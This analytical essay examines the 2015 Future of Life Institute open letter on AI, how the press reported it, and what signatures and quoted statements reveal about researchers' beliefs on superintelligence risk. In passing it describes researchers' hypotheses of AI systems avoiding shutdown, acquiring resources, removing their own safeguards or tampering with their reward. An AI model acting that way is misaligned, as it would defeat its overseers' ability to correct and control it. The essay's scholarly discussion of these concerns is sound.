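Many people would have first learned of the letter from a headline such as CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015). Statt wrote that the letter "pledges to safely and carefully coordinate progress in the field" so that AI would not grow beyond humanity's control. The letter's main verb is "recommend", and it contains no pledge or plan to coordinate anything.

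The BBC News headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* was even less accurate. The signers had recommended "expanded research" and did not ask anyone to slow down or stop. The story itself was milder and summarized AI's potential benefits, but it ended with Hawking's warning from the previous month that AI could "spell the end of the human race". Readers could easily have taken this for the view of everyone who signed.

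Among other outlets, Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* had an ominous title but explained that the signers were not calling for a ban. IFLScience's picture caption talked about acting now "to prevent the creation of terminators". Even FLI's announcement was a little stronger than the letter, since Galef wrote of "rapid progress" where the signers had agreed only that AI was "progressing steadily".

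In Popular Science, Sofge called the BBC's headline a "falsehood" and complained that neither the BBC nor CNET had quoted any of the researchers who helped to write the two documents. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, told him she was alarmed that reporters had concentrated almost entirely on superintelligence. Sofge was right about the text, but when Musk announced his $10 million gift, Sofge added a note admitting that he had underplayed FLI's interest in immediate action on superintelligence. CNET's headline described FLI's concerns more fairly than the letter itself, which it described poorly.

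## What signing the letter showed about a signer's beliefs

Some of the experts who signed FLI's letter were afraid of superintelligent machines, but others said publicly in the following days and months that they were not. One person who helped write the letter presented it as an attempt to calm such fears. Headlines about the letter were often based on the assumption that experts who signed it must have these fears.

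### Signers who were not worried

*Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research* (Ju, 2015) reports that Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, helped write the letter. Sofge interviewed him that week for Popular Science and reported that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria journalists were stirring up and to raise nearer-term concerns. Sofge's article attacked the press, and "hysteria" may have been his own word, but Selman's quoted remarks support the paraphrase. Selman complained that the popular press went for the "really extreme angle" of AI taking over, and said he and his colleagues were trying to show reporters that this was "not that big of a worry for us".

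Selman was more concerned about software that pursues a broad goal in a way its makers did not expect. Sofge's example was a mortgage lender whose system digs so deep into an applicant's data that it breaks privacy law. Selman doubted that giving a program more computing power would make its abilities grow explosively, and he thought researchers with 20 or 30 years in the field understood this better than newcomers.

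But Selman did not rule out runaway AI. He thought "a few people" should try to define the problem, and Sofge reported that he compared this to physicists calculating the effects of a cosmic disaster. By August, Selman and his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes had a grant from Musk's $10 million for very similar work, predicting whether superintelligence might be possible and, if so, when it might arrive. Anyone who knew only about the signature and the grant might have taken Selman for one of the worried researchers.

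Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote about the letter on 16 January and disclosed that he was an early signer. He thought AI that might threaten society's future was "likely still some way off", and that climate change and the financial crisis were more imminent dangers. Walsh (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*, estimated that such AI was 30 or 40 years away, though he joked that AI researchers had been saying so for the last 30 or 40 years. Walsh clearly wasn't alarmed, but his forecast doesn't show whether he shared Bostrom's concern, since Bostrom thought that people might need to start work decades ahead.

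Dileep George and Scott Phoenix signed too, although their company, Vicarious, was doing nothing about superintelligence. Sofge had asked what time and resources the company devoted to guarding against the danger, and in Popular Science he summarized Phoenix's answer as "simply not on their radar". But in an interview that August, the World Economic Forum's *How artificial intelligence is getting even smarter* (2015), Phoenix said it was good that scientists were studying the possible dangers of AI, just as it was good that others were studying asteroids and deadly viruses. He saw no reason, though, to single AI out for such frequent and fervent concern. Of the five levels of concern, he accepted level 4 (some research now) and rejected level 5 (making it a top priority).

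George (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World ‘Thrive’*, objected to the argument itself. He imagined a robot that is told to dry up some spilled water and goes on to dry up the oceans. He thought a robot smart enough to find a way to do this would very likely also be smart enough to see why it would be a problem. Bostrom would answer that a machine could fully understand the problem and still not care, because intelligence does not ensure good aims.

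The same article helps explain why George supported the letter. He believed researchers would have to give computers common sense before they could build even the first level of real AI. On this view, getting AI to do what people want is part of getting it to work at all, so a researcher can support such work without being afraid of AI. When George recalled contributing to the letter and the attached document, he mentioned verification algorithms and legal frameworks for self-driving cars, but not superintelligence.

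The two founders may also have signed for a more ordinary reason, which is that Musk, an investor in their company, was signing. Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* noted that he had joined Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher in investing $40 million in Vicarious. This may not have influenced either founder, but it would have been awkward to refuse to sign such a mild letter.

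Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and later polled other researchers about superintelligence, was the most dismissive of these signers. He told GeekWire in 2016 that the existential risk was "just way overblown", and that an asteroid was much more likely to annihilate life than AI was to turn evil. He considered the danger improbable and hundreds of years away. He gave this interview more than a year after signing, but Naam had already quoted him as a sceptic in May 2015, so he is unlikely to have been frightened when he signed in January 2015.

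### Signers and organisers who were

Russell, Legg and Bostrom signed the same four paragraphs but held a much stronger view of the danger. Bostrom had written a book on it. Legg had told an interviewer in 2011 that he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. In the 2014 article *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Russell, Hawking and two other scientists wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". All of this evidence comes from outside the letter, and the signatures alone would not have shown a reader that Russell's view differed from Etzioni's.

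FLI's founders were also worried, even though they disliked the coverage. When Krakovna objected to the press's focus on superintelligence, she told Sofge that FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people" who were trying to build beneficial machines. But in *AI risk*, her slides for a talk, Krakovna (2014) gave "existential risk" as the worst case for advanced AI. She described human-level AI as "not imminent", and listed an intelligence explosion, self-preservation and the acquisition of resources among the risks. So she thought both that a catastrophe was possible and that the press had misrepresented the letter.

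Max Tegmark held the same combination of views. *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015) lists eight ill-informed opinions that he thought were drowning out sober discussion. The first was scaremongering, and he invited readers to look at the letter and wonder how the media could have called it "apocalyptic" within a day. Most of the others were reasons for not worrying, such as the idea that machines cannot control humans. Tegmark replied that humans control tigers by being smarter, so if humans gave up being the smartest, they might also give up control.

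Tegmark also reported that most of the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference put the odds of human-level AI "during our lifetime" above 50%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) also reports that most of them put the odds above 50%, but by the end of the century. Neither source gives a count. Expecting human-level AI is different from fearing it. George also expected it eventually and hoped it would help humanity thrive.

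Sofge had underestimated how much FLI cared about the subject. His article presented superintelligence as a question that FLI hoped researchers would explore, but without urgency. Musk then announced his gift and talked about outcomes from which civilization might not recover. In a note added afterwards, Sofge admitted that he had underestimated FLI's concern, but suggested that he might instead have underestimated "just how panicked Elon Musk is". Krakovna's slides and Tegmark's essay suggest that FLI's founders were concerned in their own right. The BBC and CNET had treated the signers as alarmed because some famous signers were. Sofge made the opposite mistake when he inferred from Selman's lack of alarm that FLI was not alarmed either.

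Signers did not agree about what the letter said. George remembered it as a list of practical research topics, but Cecilia Tilli, who signed in January, remembered it as a warning. *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence* (Tilli, 2015), her summary for Slate in March, included among the letter's claims that AI "can also be extremely damaging". The letter mentions only "potential pitfalls".

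### How much a signature should change an estimate

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of AI researchers are worried about superintelligence and that every researcher sees the letter. If 80% of the worried researchers and 60% of the unworried ones would sign, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33. Learning that a researcher signed would then raise the odds that they are worried from 1:4 to 1:3, which is a rise in probability from 20% to 25%.

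Suppose instead that the letter asserts a serious risk of human extinction, and that 60% of worried researchers and 5% of unworried ones would sign it. The likelihood ratio is 12, so the odds that a signer is worried become 3 to 1, and the probability rises to 75%. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom are worried.

| | Mild letter | Letter asserting extinction risk |
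|---|---|---|
| Worried signers | 160 | 120 |
| Unworried signers | 480 | 40 |
| All signers | 640 | 160 |
| Share of signers who are worried | 25% | 75% |

The mild letter gets four times as many signatures, but each signature is much weaker evidence of what the signer believes. Collecting more signatures in the same way would not help. If 6,400 of 10,000 researchers signed the mild letter, three-quarters of the signers would still be unworried.

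The result depends mainly on what share of unworried researchers sign. If 60% of them do, the likelihood ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, even if every worried researcher signs, and the probability that a signer is worried is at most 29%.

Of the nine people from AI whom Sofge, Sherman and Naam presented as unworried, at least six signed, which is one rough check on the 60%. But these were prominent people whom FLI had good reason to approach, and many ordinary researchers may never have heard of the letter. A signature from a less prominent researcher could be more informative, because people who already followed the subject were more likely to come across the letter. If 8% of worried researchers and 2% of unworried ones signed, the likelihood ratio would be 4, and a signature would raise the probability that a researcher was worried from 20% to 50%.

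The ratio could also fall below 1. Selman wanted to calm the public, and Krakovna wanted to show that the field was responsible. Researchers who shared those aims might have signed *because* they were unworried and tired of the headlines. If 60% of worried researchers and 80% of unworried ones signed, a signature would lower the probability that a researcher was worried from 20% to about 16%. These figures are probably too extreme, since worried researchers had the strongest reason to want the research. But an outsider still cannot assume that a signature is evidence of worry.

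Some people also had reasons to dislike the letter that were largely unrelated to how worried they were. Littman, in *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future*, wrote that many of his colleagues had signed to support the importance of avoiding pitfalls, but he complained that reporters took the phrase "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" as an admission that researchers might be building something uncontrollable. He also thought the phrase implied that the field had been inattentive. A researcher who found that insulting might have refused to sign while agreeing that the work the letter called for was worth doing.

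### Letters with a more specific message

In July 2015, FLI published another open letter, this time about autonomous weapons. Its signers wanted a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. The reason given in FLI's FAQ was that if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons, an arms race would be virtually inevitable, and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

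A signature on the July letter is good evidence that a person wanted a ban, or at least was willing to say so. Researchers disagreed about a ban. Walsh had organised a debate for AAAI's conference that January, in which Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch argued for one and the roboticist Ron Arkin argued against it. Someone who agreed with Arkin could comfortably have signed the January letter, but not the July one.

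The Future of Life Institute reported in its review of 2015 that over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and over 17,000 other people had signed the weapons letter. It did not publish a similar breakdown for the January letter. The researchers who signed the weapons letter included six past presidents of AAAI. LeCun, Horvitz and Etzioni also signed it. But their signatures are evidence of their views on weapons, not on superintelligence. Etzioni could consistently want to ban weapons that might kill people within a few years while dismissing concerns about superintelligence, which he thought was centuries away.

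The closest real counterpart to the imaginary letter about extinction came in May 2023, when more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Hinton and Hassabis signed both this statement and the 2015 letter. Taken at face value, the 2023 statement commits a signer to believing there is a non-negligible chance of catastrophe (level 3) and to something close to level 5.

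### What signers of the 2023 pause letter said

People don't always literally mean what they sign. In March 2023, FLI published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. It attracted over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked some of the earliest signers why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signers.

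Struckman and Kupiec reported that almost none of the signers had much hope of a six-month pause, and several did not think it was the right step. A large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warned about. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

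Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. He signed because he saw it as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. His own worries included convincing phishing emails, cognitive and economic polarization, and the loss of white-collar jobs. He said "doomsday is not upon us" and declined to predict whether it was coming. Vardi is also on FLI's list of prominent signers of the 2015 letter.

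Many other signers wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public, or to give companies an excuse to slow down. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that after weighing it up he shared its general sentiment. Some did fear extinction. James Koppel, a programming researcher, argued that people should not build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humankind.

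The sample was small and far from random. Struckman and Kupiec chose the first hundred signers whose email addresses were public, and added nearly every early signer connected with MIT. About a quarter of the people they contacted contributed. Signers with reservations may have been keener than others to explain themselves, which would make disagreement look more common than it was. The two students, who wrote the paper for a course, acknowledged the sampling bias and small sample. They let the interviewees approve how the paper represented them, so misquotation is unlikely to explain the results.

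The percentages would not apply to the 2015 signers even if the sample had been better. By 2023, millions of people were using chatbots, and the 2023 signers were reacting to particular products and to a race between companies. The 2015 letter was also much milder, so a larger share of its signers probably accepted every sentence.

The study is more useful as evidence about how researchers treat open letters. Vardi and others signed a letter whose explicit demand and warnings they did not accept, because they liked its general direction or expected it to have a good effect. If people sign a strong letter without accepting what it says, an outsider has even less reason to assume that the signers of a mild letter hold a fear it never mentions. The study also casts doubt on the imaginary example's assumption that 5% of unworried researchers would sign a letter asserting a risk of extinction.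 If 20% would sign, the likelihood ratio falls from 12 to 3, and the probability that a signer is worried falls from 75% to 43%.

Struckman and Kupiec's method also avoids guessing likelihood ratios, because asking a representative sample of signers what they believe would directly show what share of them were worried. A short survey of the AI researchers who signed in January 2015 could have settled much of the disagreement between Sofge and the reporters he criticized.

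### The case for a broad letter

FLI's supporters can reply that the letter was broad on purpose. FLI's founders and Russell had worked on it with other AI researchers, including some signers, and they wanted people to act. Tegmark began his essay by saying that the most interesting question about AI was what people do about it, not what they think about it. If the letter had required signers to affirm a risk of extinction, FLI would almost certainly have lost Etzioni and George, and perhaps Selman, who had helped write it. Koppel similarly described the 2023 letter as an attempt to get as many people as possible to agree on some common ground.

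The agreement itself was also news. Eight months earlier, Russell and his co-authors had complained that there was little serious research, and now the president of AAAI and the heads of several leading laboratories were publicly asking for more work on making AI robust and beneficial. The idea went back at least to the AAAI panel, but far more people now supported it in public, and Musk soon gave money. But Littman accused FLI of wanting to change the research agenda dramatically to focus on "safety", and said that AI researchers and computer scientists were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion.

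This is a good defence of the letter. If only worried researchers had been willing to sign it, it could not have shown that unworried ones also supported the research. But the letter attracted both groups because signing it did not require an answer to the question they disagreed on, so the signatures cannot show how they would have answered.

FLI did not always distinguish the letter from its attachment. It wrote in its FAQ that nobody yet knew whether AI would turn out more like the internet, with relatively small risks, or more like nuclear technology, with enormous ones. But on the same page it called research into superintelligence "an important part of the open letter", which is true of the attachment but not of the four paragraphs that people signed. A reader who then saw Etzioni's name on the list could easily have concluded that he considered such research important.

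## The lists of quotations and what each quotation says

A quotation should be better evidence of belief than a signature, because the researcher usually chose the words. In May 2015, Ramez Naam published a list of quotations to show that AI researchers were not worried, and Scott Alexander published a rival list to show that some were. Both lists look weaker when compared with the original sources and with the five levels of concern: (1) superintelligence is possible, (2) it could be catastrophic, (3) the chance of catastrophe is not negligible, (4) research should start now, and (5) research should be a top priority.

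### Naam's four quotations

Naam asked on Marginal Revolution what "actual AI researchers" thought and printed a short passage from each of Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng. He then asked, in his own words, whether anyone would want a self-driving car that had opinions or might demand a raise. All four passages are in the researchers' own words, but only two deny that AI is dangerous.

Etzioni's is one of the two. He called the popular dystopian vision of AI wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy", assuming that a smart computer will create its own goals and have its own will. His argument rules out one route to catastrophe, but it does not address Bostrom's scenario, in which a machine does damage by pursuing a goal that people gave it. Alexander made this objection in his reply, but he carelessly put the words "smart computers won't create their own goals" in quotation marks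 and attributed them to an unnamed expert in Naam's post. Nobody in the post used those words, though they are a fair paraphrase of Etzioni.

The other denial is Littman's, from an essay that Brown University reprinted. Naam marked a cut in the passage with an ellipsis, and the cut was harmless: the missing sentence is about biases that keep under-represented minorities out of technology. Naam's choice of passage did more damage. Littman (2015) had divided Bostrom's scenario into three acts. He agreed that the first, steady progress in computing, was happening. He called the last, in which a single superintelligence outcompetes humanity, a "philosophical romp". He aimed his technical objections at the middle act, the intelligence explosion:

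- Somebody has to manufacture faster computers, and production costs rise exponentially along with speed.
- Physical laws limit how quickly a transistor can work.
- Most of the computational problems that people associate with human intelligence belong to a class that computer scientists believe no fast program can solve exactly.

People get around the last difficulty by "cheating", as Littman put it. They build a cartoonish mental model of the part of the world that interests them, giving up accuracy to get an answer in time. He thought even much faster computers could not accurately simulate reality faster than it happens. This is a good argument against a machine that predicts everything, but a weaker one against superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, because a machine could cheat too and would only have to do it much better than people do.

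Naam's readers saw none of this, but they did see Littman dismiss the idea of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us", which made him seem to be arguing against the plot of a film.

In his quoted passage, LeCun said that some people asked what would stop a superintelligent AI from reprogramming itself and removing its safeguards, and that most of them were not AI researchers or even computer scientists. Even if that was true, it doesn't show whether their question was a good one. In another statement, which Alexander quoted on Slate Star Codex, LeCun said that people needed to think about an AI uprising and design precautions even if the risk was very unlikely and very far off. He therefore accepted something close to level 4 while doubting level 3.

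Ng's passage is the closest to a claim about the whole field, since he was reporting what "most of the people I talk to" believed. But he was discussing whether machines were on a path to consciousness. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reprints Russell's answer to that line of thought, which was that the primary concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

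### How Alexander chose his names

Alexander published "AI Researchers On AI Risk" on 22 May and called it a "counter-list" to Naam's. He complained that Naam had quoted the same cherry-picked researchers as everyone else without mentioning that others disagreed.

The people on his list had to meet three criteria. They had to be among the most prestigious researchers, either full professors at good universities with highly cited papers or respected scientists at big companies. They also had to work in AI and machine learning, and to have made "multiple strong statements" supporting some view about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI".

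Because of the "and/or", a researcher who expected superhuman machines by 2040 and looked forward to them would qualify for a list with "AI Risk" in its title. Alexander also warned that some of the people on his list had only said publicly that the subject was important and deserved further study, which is level 4 at most.

Alexander applied the criteria loosely. Hans Moravec was a former professor who had founded a robotics company, and Steve Omohundro was a former professor who ran a think-tank devoted to beneficial technology, so neither was quite a full professor or a scientist at a big company. Alexander printed only one quotation each for five of the ten living people on the list, although he may have known of more.

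At the end of the post he thanked "some people from MIRI and FLI" for help and suggestions. Both organisations wanted more researchers to take the danger seriously and were well placed to know which ones already did. Russell and Omohundro, both on the list, were advisers to MIRI, according to a post MIRI published later that year. Russell's entry mentions his positions at CSER and FLI but not his role at MIRI.

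FLI republished parts of the post two days later. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, called it "a comprehensive review of the opinions of prominent AI researchers", but it was not comprehensive, because Alexander had deliberately looked for people on one side. Krakovna reprinted his criteria in full, so an attentive reader could have noticed this, but she did not mention that people from FLI had helped. She also repeated Alexander's claim that the two sides mostly agreed, and concluded that researchers thought hype was bad and research into potential risks was good.

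Alexander asked readers to tell him about anyone he had wrongly included or forgotten. A note at the bottom names two more candidates to look into, the computing pioneers Edward Fredkin and Marvin Minsky.

### The twelve people on the list

The table covers the ten living researchers and the two dead ones, whom Alexander put in a joint entry. The ratings are based only on the words he printed, and several of these people said different things elsewhere.

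| Person | Whose words | When | Levels | Danger described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | His own | 2014–15 and undated | 1–4 | Perhaps "species-ending problems" |
| David McAllester | His own, a reporter's and a blogger's | 2009 and 2014 | 1–4 | An "incredibly dangerous scenario" |
| Hans Moravec | Amazon's, with one phrase of his | Late 1990s | 1 | None; he welcomes the change |
| Shane Legg | His own | 2008 and undated | 1–4 | A disaster that preparation might avert |
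| Steve Omohundro | His own | 2008 | 1, 4 | Implied |
| Murray Shanahan | Amazon's | 2015 | 1, 2 | An "existential threat" |
| Marcus Hutter | His own | 2012 | 1 | A fall in the value of a single life |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | His own | 2012 and 2015 | 1, perhaps 2 | None directly; he finds Russell's concerns reasonable |
| Richard Sutton | His own, with a word missing | January 2015 | 1, loosely 4 | Hostile machines, if people enslave them |
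| Andrew Davison | His own | Undated, after 2006 | 1 | None |
| Alan Turing | His own | About 1951 | 1 | Machines taking control |
| I. J. Good | His own, cut short | 1965 | 1 | None in the part Alexander printed |

Nobody in the table expresses level 5. Russell came closest, predicting that control and safety would become central to AI as the field matured.

### Russell, McAllester and Legg

Russell's entry is the strongest on the list. He argued on his website that AI is likely to succeed, that unconstrained success brings "huge risks and huge benefits", and that people should therefore ask what they can do now to improve the odds. In an essay for the website Edge.org, he wrote that capable machines with the wrong values could cause serious problems, perhaps even the end of the human species. The essay also gives a "much more immediate reason" for research on this problem, which Alexander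 did not quote: household robots and self-driving cars will need to share many human values long before anything threatens the species.

A month before the list appeared, Russell explained his worry at more length to Quanta Magazine. He found the argument about carelessly specified goals most convincing, and gave the example of a household robot that cooks the cat because the children are hungry and the fridge is empty.

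Russell was working on a possible remedy called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a score and searches for behaviour that raises it, whereas an inverse learner watches a person's behaviour and tries to infer what score that person is pursuing. For example, a robot that sees its owner get up every morning, grind coffee beans and then look happy should conclude that the owner values coffee. Russell told Quanta that he didn't yet know whether this would be enough, because machines might need ever more exact descriptions of human values to keep behaving well as they became more intelligent. He was clearly worried, but he gave no probability of catastrophe.

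McAllester's entry needs more care because it combines three kinds of source. The phrase "incredibly dangerous scenario" comes from a November 2009 article in the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review, in which a reporter paraphrased McAllester's view that machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves. McAllester put the chance of this at 10% within 25 years and 90% within 75. He was calmer on his own blog in 2014, where he thought it "prudent to consider the issue of friendly AI" because nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. But he expected the early stages to be safe and to give researchers a chance to test ways of keeping later machines friendly.

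Alexander introduced the third passage by mentioning that McAllester had chaired a subgroup of the AAAI panel and "was described as saying" what followed. The passage begins "McAllester chatted with me", but Alexander never explained that "me" was Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist writing on the blog Computational Complexity (2009). Fortnow was recounting a conversation with McAllester, whom he knew, prompted by a news article about the panel. Readers of Alexander's version could easily have thought that McAllester said these things at the panel. Alexander also turned Fortnow's numbered notes into continuous sentences inside the quotation. In the part Alexander printed, McAllester forecasts a computer that repeatedly improves itself, but does not warn about it.

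Legg's words come from the conclusion of his doctoral thesis, where he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power" and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring an age of prosperity. In a later interview he expected AI to pass the human level in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that. He gave a similar estimate at the end of 2011, with 2025 as the most likely year and an average of 2028 because the estimate had a long tail of later dates.

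Alexander could have chosen a stronger quotation for Legg, who in 2011 had ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. Instead, he added that all three of DeepMind's founders had signed FLI's "petition on AI risks" and had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling their company to Google. The petition's name is misleading, because the letter does not contain the word "risk". The ethics board is better evidence than the signatures, because asking a buyer for a concession during a sale worth about $500 million could have cost the founders something.

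### Two entries from Amazon

For Moravec and Shanahan, Alexander copied the descriptions of their books on Amazon.

Amazon's text about Moravec's *Robot* says he predicted that machines would reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. It adds that "his is not a bleak vision" and that he embraces the idea of robots as humanity's "evolutionary heirs". Moravec's own words appear only in a phrase about "unhuman superminds" whose affairs would be to human concerns as human affairs are to those of bacteria. Alexander may have included it because many people would find that terrifying. The entry is evidence, though, that an eminent roboticist expected superintelligence and approved of it. The outcome might not count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, since robots descended from human technology could qualify as intelligent life originating on Earth.

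Shanahan's entry contains the most explicit language on the list after Russell's: the singularity "presents both an existential threat to humanity and an existential opportunity". The quotation came from advance publicity for *The Technological Singularity*, a book due out in August. Shanahan may well have approved the text, but publishers write blurbs to sell books, which favors phrases like "existential threat" over careful discussion of uncertainty. In an interview with Wired after Puerto Rico, Shanahan had put more ordinary worries ahead of a destructive super-mind. His contribution to Edge.org that January was on a different subject, whether people could make a human-level AI suffer by frustrating its goals.

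### Forecasts without a clear warning

Davison had written on his website that superhuman AI might arrive within 20 or 30 years and change the world utterly. He based this partly on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and partly on the progress he saw in his own field, computer vision. He declined to say much about whether the change would be good or bad, writing that he would "try to state facts", though he was "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp". He wanted scientists and the public to discuss it. His prediction meets Alexander's criterion of a near-term singularity, but a person outside the super-optimistic camp could still be moderately optimistic.

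The passage from Hutter's paper *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) is even harder to read as a warning. Hutter imagined a society of intelligent agents living inside ever faster computers. He distinguished a speed explosion, in which the same thinking happens faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which the thinking improves. He considered only the first inevitable in this scenario, though he thought competition for computing resources might then breed more intelligent agents. His only ominous remark is that the value of an individual life would suddenly drop, "with drastic consequences". *Can Intelligence Explode?* cites Yudkowsky's paper on the argument that AI could be a global danger, so Hutter knew the argument, but Alexander's excerpt doesn't show what he thought of it.

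Schmidhuber, one of the leading developers of neural networks, expected an intelligence explosion "within the next few decades" if trends continued. When somebody on Reddit asked him about the danger, he replied that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable", and Alexander inserted "[about AI risk]" to explain which concerns. Schmidhuber then described his theoretical design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only when it can prove that the change is good according to its original goals. Its builders therefore have a chance to give it good goals at the start. But other people might build Gödel machines with different goals. The machines would compete, and the goals best suited to the physical universe would find a niche.

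This is worrying if human-friendly goals are a poor fit for the universe, but Schmidhuber did not say whether he thought they were. Russell was less confident about the proofs. He told Quanta Magazine that it would be fairly easy to prove that DeepMind's Atari-playing program would never change its goal of maximising the score. Proving the same about a machine with a robot arm would be harder, because it might tamper with whatever produced the score. A program that could rewrite itself into any other program would be worse still, since no proof could cover all its possible successors.

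Omohundro is the hardest of the ten to classify. His paper on "basic AI drives" is one of the founding texts of the concern about superintelligence, and Alexander rightly credited him with showing that advanced systems would converge on potentially dangerous goals. But the danger appears only in Alexander's summary. In the quotation, Omohundro called it "essential" to understand these drives to secure a positive future. He was more direct in his Edge.org essay, writing that machines would probably pursue drives such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring money in "harmful anti-social ways" unless designers built in human values. He did not predict a catastrophe for humanity there either.

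### Sutton's talk in Puerto Rico

Sutton's case is the most instructive because his slides survive and Alexander summarised them closely. The outline in *Creating Human-level AI* ends with what Sutton considered the hard problem, "Sharing power", but Alexander's summary gives a different impression.

Sutton argued that human-level AI was possible because, if people are biological machines, scientists will eventually work out how they function and then find something to improve. He thought that, unless humanity destroyed itself first, economic incentives would push towards AI so strongly that nobody could forbid or control it. He estimated a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and about a 90% chance that it would eventually happen.

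His evidence was that researchers in chess, Go, language and vision had believed that human ideas mattered most, but each time methods that used more computation and data had done better. He projected from the trend in computer Go that a machine would be world champion in 2025. This was too cautious, since DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

Alexander quoted most of the later slides accurately, but he reported Sutton as saying that AIs "will not be under our control". The slide reads "The AIs will not all be under our control". Omitting "all" changes a prediction that some AIs will be outside our control into a prediction that every AI will be. In the next line, Sutton compares relations between AIs and humans to relations among people, who both compete and cooperate.

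Alexander also quoted Sutton's line "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". Sutton thought the danger lay in trying to control superintelligent machines, but on its own the line reads as a warning about superintelligence itself. It came at the end of a slide called "The enslavement problem", in which he argued that slavery is wrong and tends to "backfire and fail spectacularly". He also complained on the slide that "many here are trying to make slavery work". "Here" was FLI's conference, where some attendees were trying to work out how humans could keep control of such machines.

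He advised the audience to share power, lose its "sense of entitlement" and include AIs in its "circle of empathy". He wanted social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms to make the transition go well, and he accepted that "conventional humans will be less important". He agreed with Bostrom that superintelligence was coming and that people should prepare, but he rejected the usual view of how to prepare, so it would be wrong to count him as a supporter of research on controlling AI.

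Alexander's supporting evidence for Sutton was weaker. He mentioned another presentation in London and quoted a book by the broadcaster Glenn Beck, in which Sutton "predicts an intelligence explosion near the middle of the century". The quotation is a third party's paraphrase of a forecast, with no mention of danger.

### Turing and Good

Turing died in 1954 and Good in 2009, so their quotations could not show what AI researchers believed in 2015. They did show that concern about advanced AI was old and had respectable origins, which was a fair reply to anyone who blamed it on "random Internet crackpots".

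Alexander attributed the Turing quotation to "Can Digital Machines Think?", but it comes from "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a lecture from about 1951. Turing supposed "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines were possible, joked about intellectuals who feared for their jobs, and concluded that people would at some stage have to "expect the machines to take control". The tone is dry, and scholars could disagree about how seriously he meant it.

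Alexander quoted Good's famous conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", but left out the condition that follows it, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The omitted condition would have helped him most. Norvig ended the quotation at the same place in an essay criticising Good, so the short version evidently circulated widely.

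Good, however, opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. Gizmodo likewise wrote that he saw it as "an inescapable and beneficial milestone". If his entry included the missing clause, it would show that he noticed the problem of control and still wanted the machine built.

### How many of them warned of catastrophe

Three of the ten living people, Russell, McAllester and Legg, clearly describe a catastrophic risk in their own words. McAllester's inclusion depends partly on a short phrase in a newspaper. Shanahan is a fourth if a blurb counts as evidence of an author's opinion.

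A generous count could add three more people, for a total of seven. Omohundro was obviously concerned, Schmidhuber endorsed Russell's concerns without restating them, and Sutton foresaw disaster if people tried to enslave machines. The other three are Moravec, who was pleased rather than concerned, Davison, who mostly didn't give his own opinion, and Hutter, whose passage is mainly a forecast.

The stricter count of three was enough to refute the claim that no real experts were worried, but some readers concluded much more from the post. One early commenter on Slate Star Codex reasonably said the list demonstrated that "a bunch of researchers in the AI field are concerned with safety", but then compared the situation to global warming in climatology, where almost the whole field agrees.

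Naam's list does no better by the same standard. Two of the four people he quoted denied the danger in the passages he printed, and neither passage addressed the risk of a machine following a badly chosen goal. Naam and Alexander also both made the mistake of leaving out some of the best material for their own side. Naam omitted Littman's technical case against an intelligence explosion, and Alexander omitted Good's remark about control and Legg's ranking of AI as the century's greatest risk.

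### Other compilations

Alexander Kruel, a blogger who wrote as XiXiDu, had tried a more systematic method four years earlier. He emailed researchers a standard set of questions, and LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* preserves the email. He asked by what year they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. He asked how likely such a machine was to improve itself to vastly superhuman ability within hours, days or five years, and how important it was to study the risks before anyone built one. He also asked for the probability that humans would go extinct within 100 years because of a self-modifying AI that nobody had proved safe.

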